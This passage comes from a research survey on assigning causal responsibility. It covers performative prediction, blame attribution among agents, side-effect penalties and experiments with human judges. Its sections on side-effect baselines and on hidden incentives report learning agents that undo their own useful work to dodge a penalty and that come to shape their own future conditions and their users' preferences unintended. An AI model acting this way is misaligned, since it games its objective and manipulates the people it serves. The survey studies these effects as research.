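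One of Lee and Zrnic's algorithms suggests a way to tell these accounts apart, because it compares two predictors in the same round, for example by assigning each to half the population. The recession affects both halves equally, so any difference between them comes from the predictors. This works only if borrowers in one half do not affect those in the other, and it may miss effects that take time to build up.

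In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) drop all assumptions about how people respond, so the data in each round may depend in any way on all the predictors used so far. They prove that any learning algorithm whose average external regret shrinks towards zero produces a performatively stable sequence, meaning that in the long run no fixed predictor would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data that actually occurred.

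This theorem covers far more cases than the earlier ones but is less informative about responsibility. Every alternative is evaluated on data that the actual predictors produced, so a player who always defects against tit-for-tat has no regret. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that stable predictors are not always optimal and cite cases in which they have the highest performative loss of any predictor. A guarantee about policies would require assumptions about how outcomes respond to predictions, because no algorithm can keep policy regret low in every possible environment.

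The same paper covers several predictors at once, such as competing navigation apps whose recommendations jointly determine the traffic. An earlier result guaranteed convergence only if their combined influence was small. If each predictor influenced outcomes as strongly as the one in the coin example, the condition would be 0.25√n < 1, which allows at most 15 predictors. Farina and Perdomo's result has no such limit. If every app uses an algorithm with low external regret, no app could have done much better on the traffic that occurred by using any one fixed predictor instead.

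That result does not determine how much of a traffic jam each app caused. If a road jams only when two apps both recommend it, the apps are like the two factories on the two-dose lake, and we again need a rule such as the Shapley value to divide the responsibility between them.

Even for a single predictor, learning how people respond takes many trials. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new predictor only a few dozen times a year. They use the memoryless model of stage two, place no limit on how strongly or abruptly people respond, and let the institution choose at random among several predictors. Their algorithm finds a stable mixture of predictors, and the number of deployments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the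 required accuracy. Reaching stability therefore takes fewer deployments, but an investigator who wants to know the policy-level effect still has to find out what other predictors would have done.

### When a history-dependent setting can count as a repeated one

History-dependent processes are hard to analyse, but an investigator can treat one as a series of comparable rounds if its state resets, if only recent history affects it, or if it converges to a steady state. Irreversible change can prevent all three.

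A reset returns everything that matters to the same starting point before the next decision, so the investigator can compare rounds directly. The river resets overnight. A bank comes close if each year's borrowers are new and don't know how it treated the previous year's. But if one discharge also kills all the fish upstream, the river has not reset by the next morning, because the water is clean again but no new fish have arrived.

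If the response depends only on the last few decisions, she can group rounds into blocks, as with bounded-memory opponents. In another example from Brown and colleagues, k groups of borrowers learn about a new predictor at different speeds, and the slowest group is k − 1 rounds behind. If the bank keeps each predictor for k rounds, all the groups respond to the same one by the end of each block, and the stage-two model applies again. But no block is long enough after an irreversible change, because the response still depends on the decision that caused the change, no matter how long ago it was made.

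Memory can also be unlimited but fade. Brown and colleagues prove that if the response to past data and to the predictor is weak enough, each predictor leads to one steady distribution from any starting point. The bank can keep a predictor until the data stop changing and compare the result with another predictor's steady state. In the coin example with memory, this comparison gives the full five extra defaults per hundred riskier borrowers.

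Analysing only the steady state leaves out any harm done before the system reaches it. Brown and colleagues simulated loan applicants in three groups that learned about new predictors at different speeds. All three groups eventually received favourable forecasts at the same rate, but over the first ten rounds the fastest group received about 2 per cent more than the slowest.

Irreversible change is a deeper problem because it makes the steady state depend on the past as well as on present conduct. If a factory permanently stops discharging into a lake, any fish still alive will survive, but if the fish have already died out, the lake will stay empty. The same policy therefore has two possible steady states. Brown and colleagues exclude this case by requiring that any two populations become more alike when they face the same predictor.

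A steady state can even conceal the harm. In Saig and Rosenfeld's *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025), groups of users grow if they receive accurate predictions and shrink if they do not. Suppose users are split equally between two groups, and a predictor is 90 per cent accurate for the first and 70 per cent accurate for the second. Its average accuracy is 80 per cent. If the predictor is never retrained, the second group shrinks towards nothing and the average rises towards 90 per cent, although the predictor has not improved. An investigator who arrives later will find an accurate system and no dissatisfied group. Saig and Rosenfeld ask whether a system might look fair today because it drove some groups out earlier.

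An investigator can still assess responsibility in such cases by including the irreversible change in the state, as Botta and colleagues do with the commitment to severe climate impacts. She must then compare whole histories, and her conclusion depends more on a model of the history that did not happen.

### Whether to begin with simple models

The main objection to staged modelling is that the early stages assume away the effects being studied. In the stage-one model, the bank can't be responsible for any default, and the stage-two model can't represent harm that continues after the predictor is gone. In their paper on deployments, Farina and Perdomo call the usual restrictions on how predictions influence people "patently false in practice". Any institution that acts on a threshold can violate these restrictions.

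One argument for simple models is that they isolate one mechanism at a time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner consider the simplicity of the memoryless distribution map a virtue because the map describes only how deploying a predictor affects the data. Saig and Rosenfeld begin with a predictor that is never retrained, so that any change in the results must come from the population. Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge that they could have treated the problem as reinforcement learning, a much more general theory of sequential decisions, but argue that this would have obscured the features that make performative prediction interesting and tractable.

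The later models also contain the earlier ones as special cases. Setting δ to 1 in the model with memory, or α to 0 in the model with outside change, gives the stage-two model. The randomised version of stability also agrees with the original when the original assumptions hold. Farina and Perdomo prove that, in that case, averaging the parameters of the mixtures their algorithm finds gives a single stable predictor. The definitions from 2020 therefore remain useful even where the assumptions fail.

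Comparing stages also shows which assumption a conclusion depends on. In the example with ε = 0.6, the memory term alone makes the forecasts grow without limit. Saig and Rosenfeld find that with regular retraining and unlimited data and computing power, two groups can coexist only in an unstable balance, but that the balance can be stable when data or computing power is limited. The conclusion that one group will displace the others therefore depends partly on these idealised conditions.

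None of these arguments shows that an early model is close to the truth. Even if a later model includes an earlier one as a special case, a real bank may be far from that case. Brown and colleagues concede that there is no clear way to verify in practice that a fixed transition rule exists, or to determine how sensitive it is, and they recommend reading their theorems as conditional statements. An investigator also can't correct an estimate from a simple model just by adding a safety margin, because a one-round estimate is too low if the response builds up over time and too high if people react at first and then lose interest.

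There is therefore a strong case for starting with simple models to define terms or find out which assumptions matter, but a much weaker one for using an early model to decide who caused a particular harm. Anyone who uses an early model this way should first show that the effects it leaves out are absent or small, especially if leaving them out favours the agent, as it favours the bank in stage one.

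## Computer experiments with simulated and artificial agents

In a computer experiment, the researcher writes the rules by which one state leads to the next, so her model of the process leaves nothing out. She can also record every random number the program draws, go back to any earlier point and run the process again with one act changed. If the random numbers stay the same, any difference in the outcome comes from that act. Simulations are therefore a good way to test whether a definition of responsibility gives sensible answers.

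### Dividing the blame for a team's poor results

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study teams whose members share one reward. A team's shortfall is the difference between the reward it could expect under its best joint policy and the reward it can expect under the policies its members actually follow. The problem is to give each member a score for its part in the shortfall. They would like a method of scoring to have these properties, among others:

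- efficiency: the scores add up to the shortfall;
- symmetry: members who contribute equally to the shortfall get equal scores;
- invariance: a member who could not help any part of the team to do better gets 0;
- performance monotonicity: a member's score never rises when it adopts a policy that improves the team's result, as long as the others keep to theirs.

A proof shows that no method can have all four properties. The Shapley value has the first three but not the fourth, as a constructed example shows. In the example, a driver steers badly and a supervisor can take the wheel. The journey is worth 0 if she leaves him alone and 4 if she takes over. With a good driver, it would be worth 10 if she left him alone, but still 4 if she took over.

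| Method | Supervisor's score if she leaves him alone | Supervisor's score if she takes over | Total blame if she leaves him alone (shortfall 10) | Total blame if she takes over (shortfall 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Marginal contribution | 4 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Average participation | 3 | 1 | 8 | 2 |

The supervisor improves the result by taking over, yet her blame under the Shapley value rises from 2 to 3. Half of the calculation measures how much worse she would make the result if the driver had already improved, and always taking over would make it worse by 6. Marginal contribution measures only how much a member could improve the result by changing its own policy. Her blame falls under this method when she takes over, but the total blame can exceed the shortfall or be zero. Average participation is the researchers' own compromise. For each possible subgroup,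 it takes the improvement the subgroup could achieve and divides it equally among the members who matter to the result, then averages over the subgroups. The total blame never exceeds the shortfall, and the method satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity.

In their first simulation, which resembles this example, one agent steers a figure across a grid with dangerous squares, and another can override it but incurs a penalty for doing so. They trained the overriding agent with models of its partner of varying accuracy. Its blame should be lowest when its model is exactly right, because its policy then suits its real partner best. Marginal contribution and average participation gave this result, but the Shapley value did not.

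In another simulation, four agents lose a point at every step unless at least *m* of them choose the lower of two paths, and all four always choose the upper one. If *m* is 1, any agent could have prevented the whole loss, so each agent's marginal contribution equals the whole loss and the total is four times the loss. If *m* is 2 or more, no agent could have prevented the loss alone, so the total is 0. But-for effects follow the same pattern in the two-dose and one-dose lakes. The Shapley value always distributes exactly the whole loss. By its formula, average participation distributes all of the loss when *m* is 1, but only 73, 33 and 7 per cent when *m* is 2, 3 and 4, so it accounts for less of the loss when more agents needed to coordinate.

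An investigator often has to estimate the agents' policies from data. The researchers therefore require that uncertainty about the policies never increase anyone's blame. This requirement is named after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer. In the simulations, using the best single estimate of the policies typically over-blamed agents, and more so as the uncertainty grew. The methods corrected to meet the requirement never over-blamed anyone, but they assigned less total blame as the uncertainty grew.

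They conclude that no method is best for every purpose. Performance monotonicity matters if the scores are used as penalties, since a penalty should not discourage improvement. It matters less if the aim is to explain the shortfall. For example, a supervisor who always takes over really would hold back a good driver, and the Shapley value reflects this effect.

### Who caused a lost card game

Attributing a particular failure requires finding the decisions that caused it. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) shows how standard definitions of actual causality go wrong when one decision responds to another.

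In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water, and his policy is to poison it unless it is already poisoned. He poisons it the first time and the victim dies. If he had not, he would have poisoned it the second time, so the but-for test requires changing both decisions. Under this test, the cause of death is therefore the combination of poisoning the water the first time and *not* poisoning it the second time. In another example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the water, and the assassin sees this and poisons the wine. If the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. Halpern's revised definition nevertheless counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death, because it can hold other acts at their actual values, and with the poison still in the wine, an antidote there would have saved the victim.

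The paper proposes two conditions to exclude such results. An act can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the alternative course of events. A cause must also not include, or rely on, more changes than are needed to alter the outcome. The paper's own definition starts from the smallest set of changes that would have altered the outcome. Within that set, decisions that the agents made on unchanged information form the cause, and the rest are background circumstances. Under this definition, the only cause is the assassin's first poisoning in the first example and his poisoning of the wine in the second.

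The paper also corrects an odd feature of Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. Under their measure, an assassin who would have tried again has a degree of only 1/2, because two of his decisions would have to change, but he would have a degree of 1 if he had planned a single attempt. The paper does not count an agent's own further misdeeds, so the degree is 1 in both cases. The same correction would stop a factory from reducing its responsibility for today's discharge by being ready to discharge again tomorrow.

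The test used a team version of Goofspiel. Each of four players holds cards numbered from 1 to N. In every round the program turns over a prize card, everyone plays a card, and the team with the higher total wins points equal to the prize. The two players on one team follow simple fixed rules. The program treats the other team, which plays partly at random, as part of the environment. For each N from 4 to 8, the researchers took 50 games that the first team had failed to win. They kept the shuffled deck and the opponents' random draws the same and searched for changes of up to four cards that would have made the first team win.

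The outcome of even a simple game can have many causes. In one five-card game, the prizes came up in descending order, both players matched each prize with the card of the same value, and the score was 0–0. The search found 19 combinations of a cause and the circumstances in which it would have made the difference. For instance, the first player would have won by a point by opening with either of their two lowest cards instead of the 5. As the researchers' attribution methods used more of this information, they gradually assigned less responsibility to the first player and more to the second.

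In most games with six cards each, or twelve decisions for the pair, the but-for test broke the first condition for at least three decisions, compared with at least two for Halpern's definition. Most games had 13 or more causes under Halpern's definition, and at least four of them relied on unnecessary changes. Removing those affected Chockler and Halpern's degrees in only one game out of 250, but it affected other methods considerably. The largest shifts in responsibility, which reached 112 per cent in total, are maximums over all the games, and the researchers chose them to show how unfair an attribution could become. A typical shift may be much smaller. The simulation measures how often the older definitions break the two conditions, but it cannot establish that the conditions are right.

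Searching every combination of changes becomes impossible as games grow longer. In 2023, Triantafyllou and Radanovic reported a method that explores only the more promising combinations and estimates the degrees of responsibility with a fixed amount of computation. They tested it on three card games.

### Effects that pass through other agents

An act often changes the outcome because somebody else responds to it. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) simulate the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI program recommends one of eight treatments and a clinician accepts or overrides it. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier. Suppose treatment fails but would probably have succeeded if the program had recommended something else at one point. The other treatment may have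 been better for the patient, or recommending it may merely have led the clinician to override the program.

To separate these possibilities, the researchers compare three runs:

1. the run as it happened;
2. a run with the different recommendation, in which everyone responds naturally;
3. a run with all of the program's original recommendations, in which the clinician nevertheless does what she did in run 2.

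The difference in outcome between runs 3 and 1 is the part of the recommendation's effect that passes through the clinician. Run 3 serves only to isolate this part. It could hardly happen in a hospital, since the clinician responds to events that have not taken place.

The researchers simulated 100 failed treatments at each of several levels of the clinician's trust in the program. They selected 9,197 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. Even when trust was fairly high (0.6 on a scale where 1 is complete trust), the effect through the clinician exceeded 75 percentage points for nearly 40 per cent of the program's selected actions. An investigator who looked only at total effects would have blamed the program for poor treatment in many cases where a different recommendation would have worked mainly by changing what the clinician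 did.

*Agent-Specific Effects* measures an action's effect through one route at a time, while *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides up the whole effect. In one simulated treatment that failed, the clinician accepted the program's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. If she had instead given drugs to raise the patient's blood pressure, treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82.

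The researchers divide the total effect in two steps. If the patient had received the original treatment at step 10, but the clinician and the program had afterwards acted as they would have after the alternative, the chance of success would have been 0.374. This part of the effect passes through later decisions and makes up 45.6 per cent of the total. Letting the alternative treatment also act on the patient's condition raises the chance to 0.82, and this increase of 0.446 makes up the other 54.4 per cent. The researchers then use the Shapley value to divide the first part between the program's later decisions (26.5 per cent of the total) and the clinician's (19.1 per cent).

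They suggest that these figures could refine judgements of blame. A clinician who had never worked with this version of the program could foresee how the drugs would affect the patient, but perhaps not how the program would respond. She would then bear 73.5 per cent of the blame for her decision instead of all of it.

This precision depends on a choice of order. One could instead let the treatment act on the patient first, with everyone's later decisions as recorded, and attribute the rest of the effect to the decisions. The two orders give the same shares only if the routes contribute independently. In a second simulation, the effect through decisions alone and the effect through the environment alone did not add up to the total. The separate effects through the clinician and the program also did not add up to their joint effect, with discrepancies of up to 95 per cent, so the researchers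 use the Shapley value at that stage.

In the second simulation, a language model instructed two actors to collect and deliver objects. When the researchers forced one actor to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, the language model changed its instruction and sent the actor to the green delivery point. Oddly, the method assigned the language model none of the effect, because only the actor could change anything in the grid. This is a reasonable record of whose movements carried the effect, but it would be a poor guide to responsibility in an organisation, where the people who give orders often don't carry them out themselves.

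### Groups that block the same path

Overdetermination can also arise when agents simply get in each other's way. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, simulate robots and pedestrians on a grid and count the moves open to each of them. If an agent has *n* moves as things are, and would have had *n′* if the members of some group had stood still, the group's influence on it is roughly

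(n′ − n) / n′.

In one scene, a robot and a pedestrian both block the same two moves of a second pedestrian. If only one of them had stood still, she would have gained no moves, so each has an influence of 0. If both had stood still, she would have gained two moves, so the group measure detects responsibility that the individual measure misses. An accompanying procedure ranks agents by whether they restrict someone on their own, only together with others, or only after others have already done so.

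This measure also depends on its baseline. George and colleagues assume that everyone should have stood still, which is natural for pedestrians at a crossing. On a motorway, a car that stopped would restrict the others more than one that kept moving.

### What each baseline makes an agent do

Researchers who penalise side effects have tested their baselines by watching what agents do to avoid the penalty. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna and her colleagues used small grid worlds with conveyor belts. In one, a belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person while the agent walks to an unrelated goal. In another, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off the belt, which would otherwise fall off the end and break.

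| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes the sushi away before the person can eat it | rescues the vase |
| Inaction throughout | leaves the sushi alone | rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts it back on the belt |
| Inaction from the current step | leaves the sushi alone | rescues the vase and leaves it safe |

The agent removes the sushi because an eaten dish would count as a change from the starting state. Returning the vase to the belt is offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own useful work. Measuring effects against inaction throughout can encourage offsetting, but measuring them against inaction from the current step does not.

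These results do not show that inaction from the current step is the best baseline for responsibility. To judge whether the agent saved the vase, we need to know what would have happened if it had never acted. That baseline gives the correct comparison, and it produced the worst behaviour with the vase because the penalty covered every difference from it, including the good ones.

### Learners that change their own future

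The side-effect tests give an agent a reason to avoid changing its surroundings. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, instead tested whether learners come to influence later rounds without being rewarded for it. Their simplest test resembles a prisoner's dilemma between the learner and its future self. Defecting earns more reward in the present round, while cooperating increases the reward in the next. The learner is trained to maximise only the present round's reward, so it should always defect.

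Learners defected when trained by a standard method that gradually reinforces rewarded actions. They could come to cooperate when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Each learner still valued only the present round, but the selection compared results over many rounds, which favored learners that had improved their own circumstances. Depending on the settings, some learners that estimated the value of each action also cooperated without this selection.

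Periodic selection therefore has the same effect as batching, whether or not its designer intends it to. The researchers largely eliminated the tendency to cooperate by regularly moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner no longer inherited the conditions it had created.

A similar pattern appeared in a simulated recommendation service, where population-based training increased the learners' influence on which users stayed and what they liked. Such a learner is causally responsible for the changes in its users, although it does not represent or value the future and does not intend the changes under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. An investigator also has to examine how the designers chose which learners to keep, because the reward function alone would suggest that the learner had no incentive to cause these changes.

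### Finding the decisive mistake in a team of language models

In a team of language models, one model may plan, another search the web and a third write code, and the team leaves a complete written record of its work. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected records of failed tasks from 127 such systems in a dataset called Who&When. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed.

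The researchers then asked language models to identify which agent made the mistake and at which step. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time. The best for identifying the step was right only 14.2 per cent of the time, and some methods did worse than guessing. Models were better at naming the agent when they read the whole record at once, but better at locating the mistake when they went through it step by step. These figures date from early 2025 and are a starting point for comparison, not a measure of current models, which have improved greatly since then.

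The definition is part of the difficulty. If a search program returns a wrong figure and a coding program would have mishandled even the right one, correcting either mistake alone leaves the task a failure, so no step is decisive, as in the case of the one-dose lake. The annotators still had to name one agent and one step, and a score on the dataset measures agreement with their judgement. A more direct test would restart each team from the marked step with the mistake corrected. Because a language model's output is usually partly random, this would take many restarts, and the result would be a probability of success.

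### Why a rerun needs more than an accurate model

Investigators cannot treat a real patient twice from the same moment, but they can build a simulator from hospital records and rerun it. Even a simulator that matches every frequency in the records may be wrong about an individual patient.

Suppose treatments A and B each cure half of all patients, and a patient who received A dies. A simulator could draw a number between 0 and 1 for each patient and let both treatments work when it is above 0.5, so the patient would also have died under B. Another simulator could let A work when the number is above 0.5 and B work when it is below, so B would certainly have saved him. Both simulators predict the same results for any group of patients and any clinical trial, so, as with the fish kills in the river, no amount of such data can show which is right.

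The sepsis studies settle this by ranking the possible results of each random event and assuming that a higher draw never leads to a lower-ranked result, whatever the agents do. *Agent-Specific Effects* tests how much the estimated effects depend on this ranking, using a simulation where six agents move through a network and the researchers know the true model. Small errors in the agents' estimated policies had little influence on the estimates. A wrong ranking could distort them considerably, although exactly reversing the correct ranking distorted them relatively little.

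When the ranking is unknown, Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest calculating the range of effects that the data allow instead of a single figure. For the patient who died under treatment A, the chance that B would have saved him could be anything from 0 to 1. Further assumptions would narrow the range, but a doctor would have to justify them from what she knows about the treatments, because rerunning the simulator only repeats the assumptions built into it.

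## Experiments with people

Experiments with people can measure how they judge someone else's responsibility, how responsible they feel themselves, or how they act. These are easy to confuse. Someone may behave well because she feels responsible for the outcome, or because she expects to be punished for behaving badly or rewarded later for behaving well.

Much of this research uses the idea of a pivotal agent, one whose act was a but-for cause of the outcome. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1 for a pivotal agent. For other agents, it is lower the more changes are needed to make them pivotal.

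### Judging people who act at the same time

Engl (2022), in *A Theory of Causal Responsibility Attribution*, asked 99 people at the University of Cologne to judge cases with the same structure as the two lakes. Person A and Person B each choose Option 1 or Option 2 without seeing the other's choice. In one version, an event happens only if both choose Option 1, like the deaths in the two-dose lake. In the other, it happens if at least one of them chooses Option 1, as in the one-dose lake. Participants rated A's responsibility for the event after both people had chosen Option 1 and it had happened.

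In the two-dose version, 58 per cent of participants said that A was "very" responsible, compared with 35 per cent in the one-dose version. Under the but-for test, A is not responsible at all in the one-dose version, but only 6 per cent of participants agreed. Dividing responsibility equally between A and B would give the same rating in both versions. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, 1 in the two-dose version and 1/2 in the one-dose version, correctly predict that the second rating is lower but still above zero.

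Participants saw the two versions side by side, which may have encouraged them to give different answers. They could also earn €6 by choosing the most common answer in their session, so the ratings measure what they expected others to think as much as their own views.

Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, studied blame in teams whose members had different roles. In a cooking contest, four chefs prepare two starters, a main dish and a dessert. The team wins if at least one starter, the main dish and the dessert all succeed. Participants read that the team had lost and rated how much they blamed each chef. The table gives the results for a chef whose starter failed, from 83 students in Jerusalem and 61 in London. The London students judged a computer game with the same structure.

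| Who succeeded | But-for test | Equal split among those who failed | Degree of responsibility | Blame, Jerusalem (7-point scale) | Blame, London (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 5.55 | 5.75 |
| The other starter chef | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 4.46 | 3.69 |
| The main-dish chef | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5.43 | 6.00 |
| The main-dish and dessert chefs | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | not tested | 6.95 |

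The chef received less blame when the other starter succeeded, even though fewer people were left to share it. An equal split predicts that the chef would receive more. The degree of responsibility predicts the decrease, because the team no longer needed this chef's starter. But it also predicts that blame should rise when only the main dish succeeds, and blame did not rise significantly in either group.

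The measure also fails to explain why participants blamed the main-dish and dessert chefs more than the starter chefs when everyone failed. All four have a degree of 1/3, because two other results would have to change before any of them became pivotal. Zultan and colleagues suggest that people also consider how many ways there are to make someone pivotal. The dessert chef would become pivotal if the main dish and either starter had succeeded, whereas a starter chef would become pivotal only if the main dish and the dessert had both succeeded. If the separate routes require n<sub>1</sub>, n<sub>2</sub>, … changes, their revised measure replaces the smallest number of changes with

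N = 1 / (1/n<sub>1</sub> + 1/n<sub>2</sub> + …),

and responsibility is again 1/(N + 1). The dessert chef has two routes of two changes each, so N is 1 and the degree is 1/2.

In a test of the revision, 40 people judged a new team, which won if D succeeded and either C or both A and B also succeeded. When all four failed, the original measure gives C and D 1/2 each. The revised measure raises D to 0.6 because D's result could become decisive in two ways, through one change (C succeeding) or two (A and B both succeeding). Participants gave D 19.3 points out of 20, C 15.4, and A and B about 13 each, which is the order the revised measure predicts. However, they blamed C less when B succeeded, which neither measure predicts.

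The number of routes is only one possible explanation. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) propose that judgements depend both on whether someone was pivotal and on how critical she seemed before anyone acted. The team always needs a dessert but can do without one of the starters. People may therefore hold the dessert chef to a higher standard from the start, without considering routes afterwards.

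Probabilities known beforehand also affect judgements of people who were certainly pivotal. In another of Engl's cases, which 60 people judged, an event happens if A and B choose the same option. Both choose Option 1, so A is pivotal. 88 per cent of participants called A very responsible when B had been 90 per cent likely to choose that option, compared with 27 per cent when B had been 10 per cent likely to choose it.

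In the second case, A's choice lowered the probability of the event from 90 to 10 per cent. Under a measure that counts only increases in probability, A would not be responsible, but only 12 per cent of participants said that A was not responsible at all. Engl accounts for such answers with a weighted average of the degree of responsibility after the event and the expected value of that degree beforehand. The weights can differ from person to person, so his experiment tests predictions about which of two ratings is higher, not about their exact values.

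### Acting when others may do the harm anyway

A factory on the one-dose lake may reason that the fish will die whatever it does. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested whether people act on such reasoning. In the individual version, each of 124 participants could take €10 and have a mouse killed, or take nothing and let it live. In the group version, another 128 people made the choice in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. Anyone who chose the money received €10, and if even one person in a group chose it, all eight of the group's mice died.

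Of the people who decided alone, 46.0 per cent chose money over sparing a mouse, compared with 58.6 per cent of those in groups, whose choice could kill eight mice instead of one. Group members were also more likely to choose the money if they thought it less likely that everyone else would spare the mice.

A simple calculation explains why a selfish choice becomes more attractive in a group. Let c be how bad a participant considers the deaths, measured in units of the benefit of €10, and b her estimated chance of being pivotal. If she takes the money, she gains 1 and the mice certainly die. If she refuses it, she saves them with probability b. She should therefore take the money if

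b × c ≤ 1.

At b = 1, she refuses whenever the deaths seem worse to her than losing €10, but at b = 0.25 she refuses only if they seem more than four times as bad as that loss.

All the mice in the group version died, compared with 46 per cent in the individual version. Most of this difference comes from the rule, not changed behaviour. If each person in a group of eight had spared the mice as often as people did alone, all eight would have done so in fewer than 1 per cent of groups. The share of people who chose not to spare the mice rose from 46.0 per cent in the individual version to 58.6 per cent in the group version, which is better evidence that people react to being less pivotal.

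Even this change may not come from feeling less responsible. A participant may understand that her sacrifice will probably achieve nothing, or may resent giving up €10 while others keep theirs. Falk and colleagues measured choices and beliefs but did not directly measure felt responsibility. Between 13 and 18 per cent of people, depending on the estimation method, seemed to refuse the money whatever they expected others to do.

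The link between beliefs and choices is also weaker evidence than the comparison between the two versions, because selfish people may expect others to be selfish too. To check whether participants adjusted their beliefs to excuse themselves, the researchers asked 87 uninvolved people to estimate the chance of being pivotal in a similar experiment about charity. Their average estimate was close to the participants' own. This makes widespread self-deception less likely, but a person's character could still influence both her belief and her choice.

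Engl reanalysed the data and found that the share of people taking the money rose steadily with the number of others they expected to take it. He argues that people responded to how far they were from being pivotal, because if they had responded only to whether they were pivotal, the share should have jumped between an expectation of 0 and 1 and then stayed level. This assumes that people were certain of their guesses. Someone whose best guess is that two others will take the money may still see some chance that nobody else will, and that chance shrinks as her guess rises. The steady increase therefore fits both explanations.

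Whether a participant caused a death also depends, less obviously, on the baseline. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have died without the study. A participant who took the money in the individual version caused a death compared with refusing it, but not compared with a world without the experiment. She learned that the mice were surplus only afterwards, so that fact could not have excused her choice.

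### Who moved last, and what they knew

Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *When contributions make a difference*, asked 41 people to judge teams in an invented sport. Three athletes perform one after another, each scoring from 0 to 10, and the team needs at least 15 points to qualify. The important cases are those where all three score the same, because only their order distinguishes the athletes.

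If each of the three athletes scores 4, the team fails, but it would have succeeded if any one of them had scored 7. Each is therefore pivotal and has a degree of responsibility of 1. If each scores 2, the team would have failed even if one of them had got a perfect score. None is pivotal, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. In both cases, the but-for test and the degree of responsibility therefore give the same result for all three athletes, whatever their order.

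Participants did so only when the result was still undecided before the last athlete of a losing team performed. If the team had already lost before her turn, they gave her about 2 points less blame than her teammates, on a scale from 0 to 10. If it had already qualified, they gave her about 2.8 points less credit. If it qualified but the result was undecided before her turn, they gave her only 0.7 points less credit.

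The reduction might come from the order of events or from what the athlete knew. In a second experiment, 78 people judged the same scores but read that the athletes did not know how their teammates had done. The difference between the last athlete and the others almost disappeared, whether the athletes performed together or in turn. Only an athlete who knows that her team has already lost can use that as an excuse for not trying hard.

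The participants were therefore not judging causal responsibility alone. The scores, the rule and each athlete's effect on the result were the same in both experiments, and only the athletes' knowledge differed.

Even when the result was settled, participants blamed the last athlete less for a high score than for a low one, so being pivotal did not fully explain their judgments either. A high score shows that she could have helped in a closer contest, while a low score could mean that she lacked the ability or only that she had no reason to try.

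Two of Engl's cases, each judged by 39 people, also involve decisions made in sequence. Person A can either bring about event X immediately or let B choose between X and Y. In the first case, A lets B choose. If B chooses Y, A is pivotal because A could have prevented Y. If B chooses X, A could not have prevented it, much like a clemency board that supports a petition the governor then refuses. Participants held A less responsible for X than for Y, but 74 per cent still held A at least a little responsible for X. None of the measures based on being pivotal explains this.

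In the other case, A brings about X at once and B never gets to choose. When B would have chosen Y with probability 0.9, 87 per cent of participants called A very responsible for X, compared with 41 per cent when that probability was 0.1. People take account of choices that someone would have made but never got to make. Shi objected to assigning responsibility on this basis because nobody can observe what someone plans to choose, but Engl avoided this problem by telling participants the probabilities.

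How people act also depends on what has already happened. Falk and colleagues repeated their experiment using donations to a charity for children with cancer. Participants deciding alone chose between €10 for themselves and a €15 donation, and 39.7 per cent kept the money. In groups of eight choosing at the same time, 58.3 per cent kept it, even though just one person keeping the money would cancel a €120 donation. When 30 further groups chose in turn and could see earlier choices, 72.1 per cent kept the money.

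While the donation was still intact, 32 per cent of those choosing took the €10. After someone had destroyed it, 95 per cent did, but by then taking the money did the charity no further harm. The 72.1 per cent who took the money therefore include both people who destroyed the donation and people who could no longer save it, so the figure is a poor measure of how many were willing to do harm.

### Letting someone else decide

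A decision-maker can also avoid making a harmful choice by giving it to someone else. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, studied this with students in Zurich, in groups of a decision-maker, a delegate and two recipients. The decision-maker picks one of two options or leaves the choice to the delegate. The fair option gives everyone 5 points, and the unfair one gives the decision-maker and the delegate 9 each and the recipients 1 each. After the choice, a recipient can spend one point to take away up to seven from the others.

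Recipients decided in advance how they would respond to each possible course of events. The table gives the average number of points they took away after an unfair result.

| How the unfair result came about | From the decision-maker | From the delegate |
|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The delegate chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The decision-maker let a die choose, and it came up unfair | 2.98 | 0.68 |
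| The delegate chose it, and the decision-maker could only be fair or delegate | 1.53 | 2.85 |

When the delegate chooses unfairly, both players are pivotal, because the decision-maker could have chosen the fair option at the start and the delegate could have chosen it later. The recipients still took three times as many points from the delegate as from the decision-maker, which fits Hart and Honoré's view that people treat a later free choice as special.

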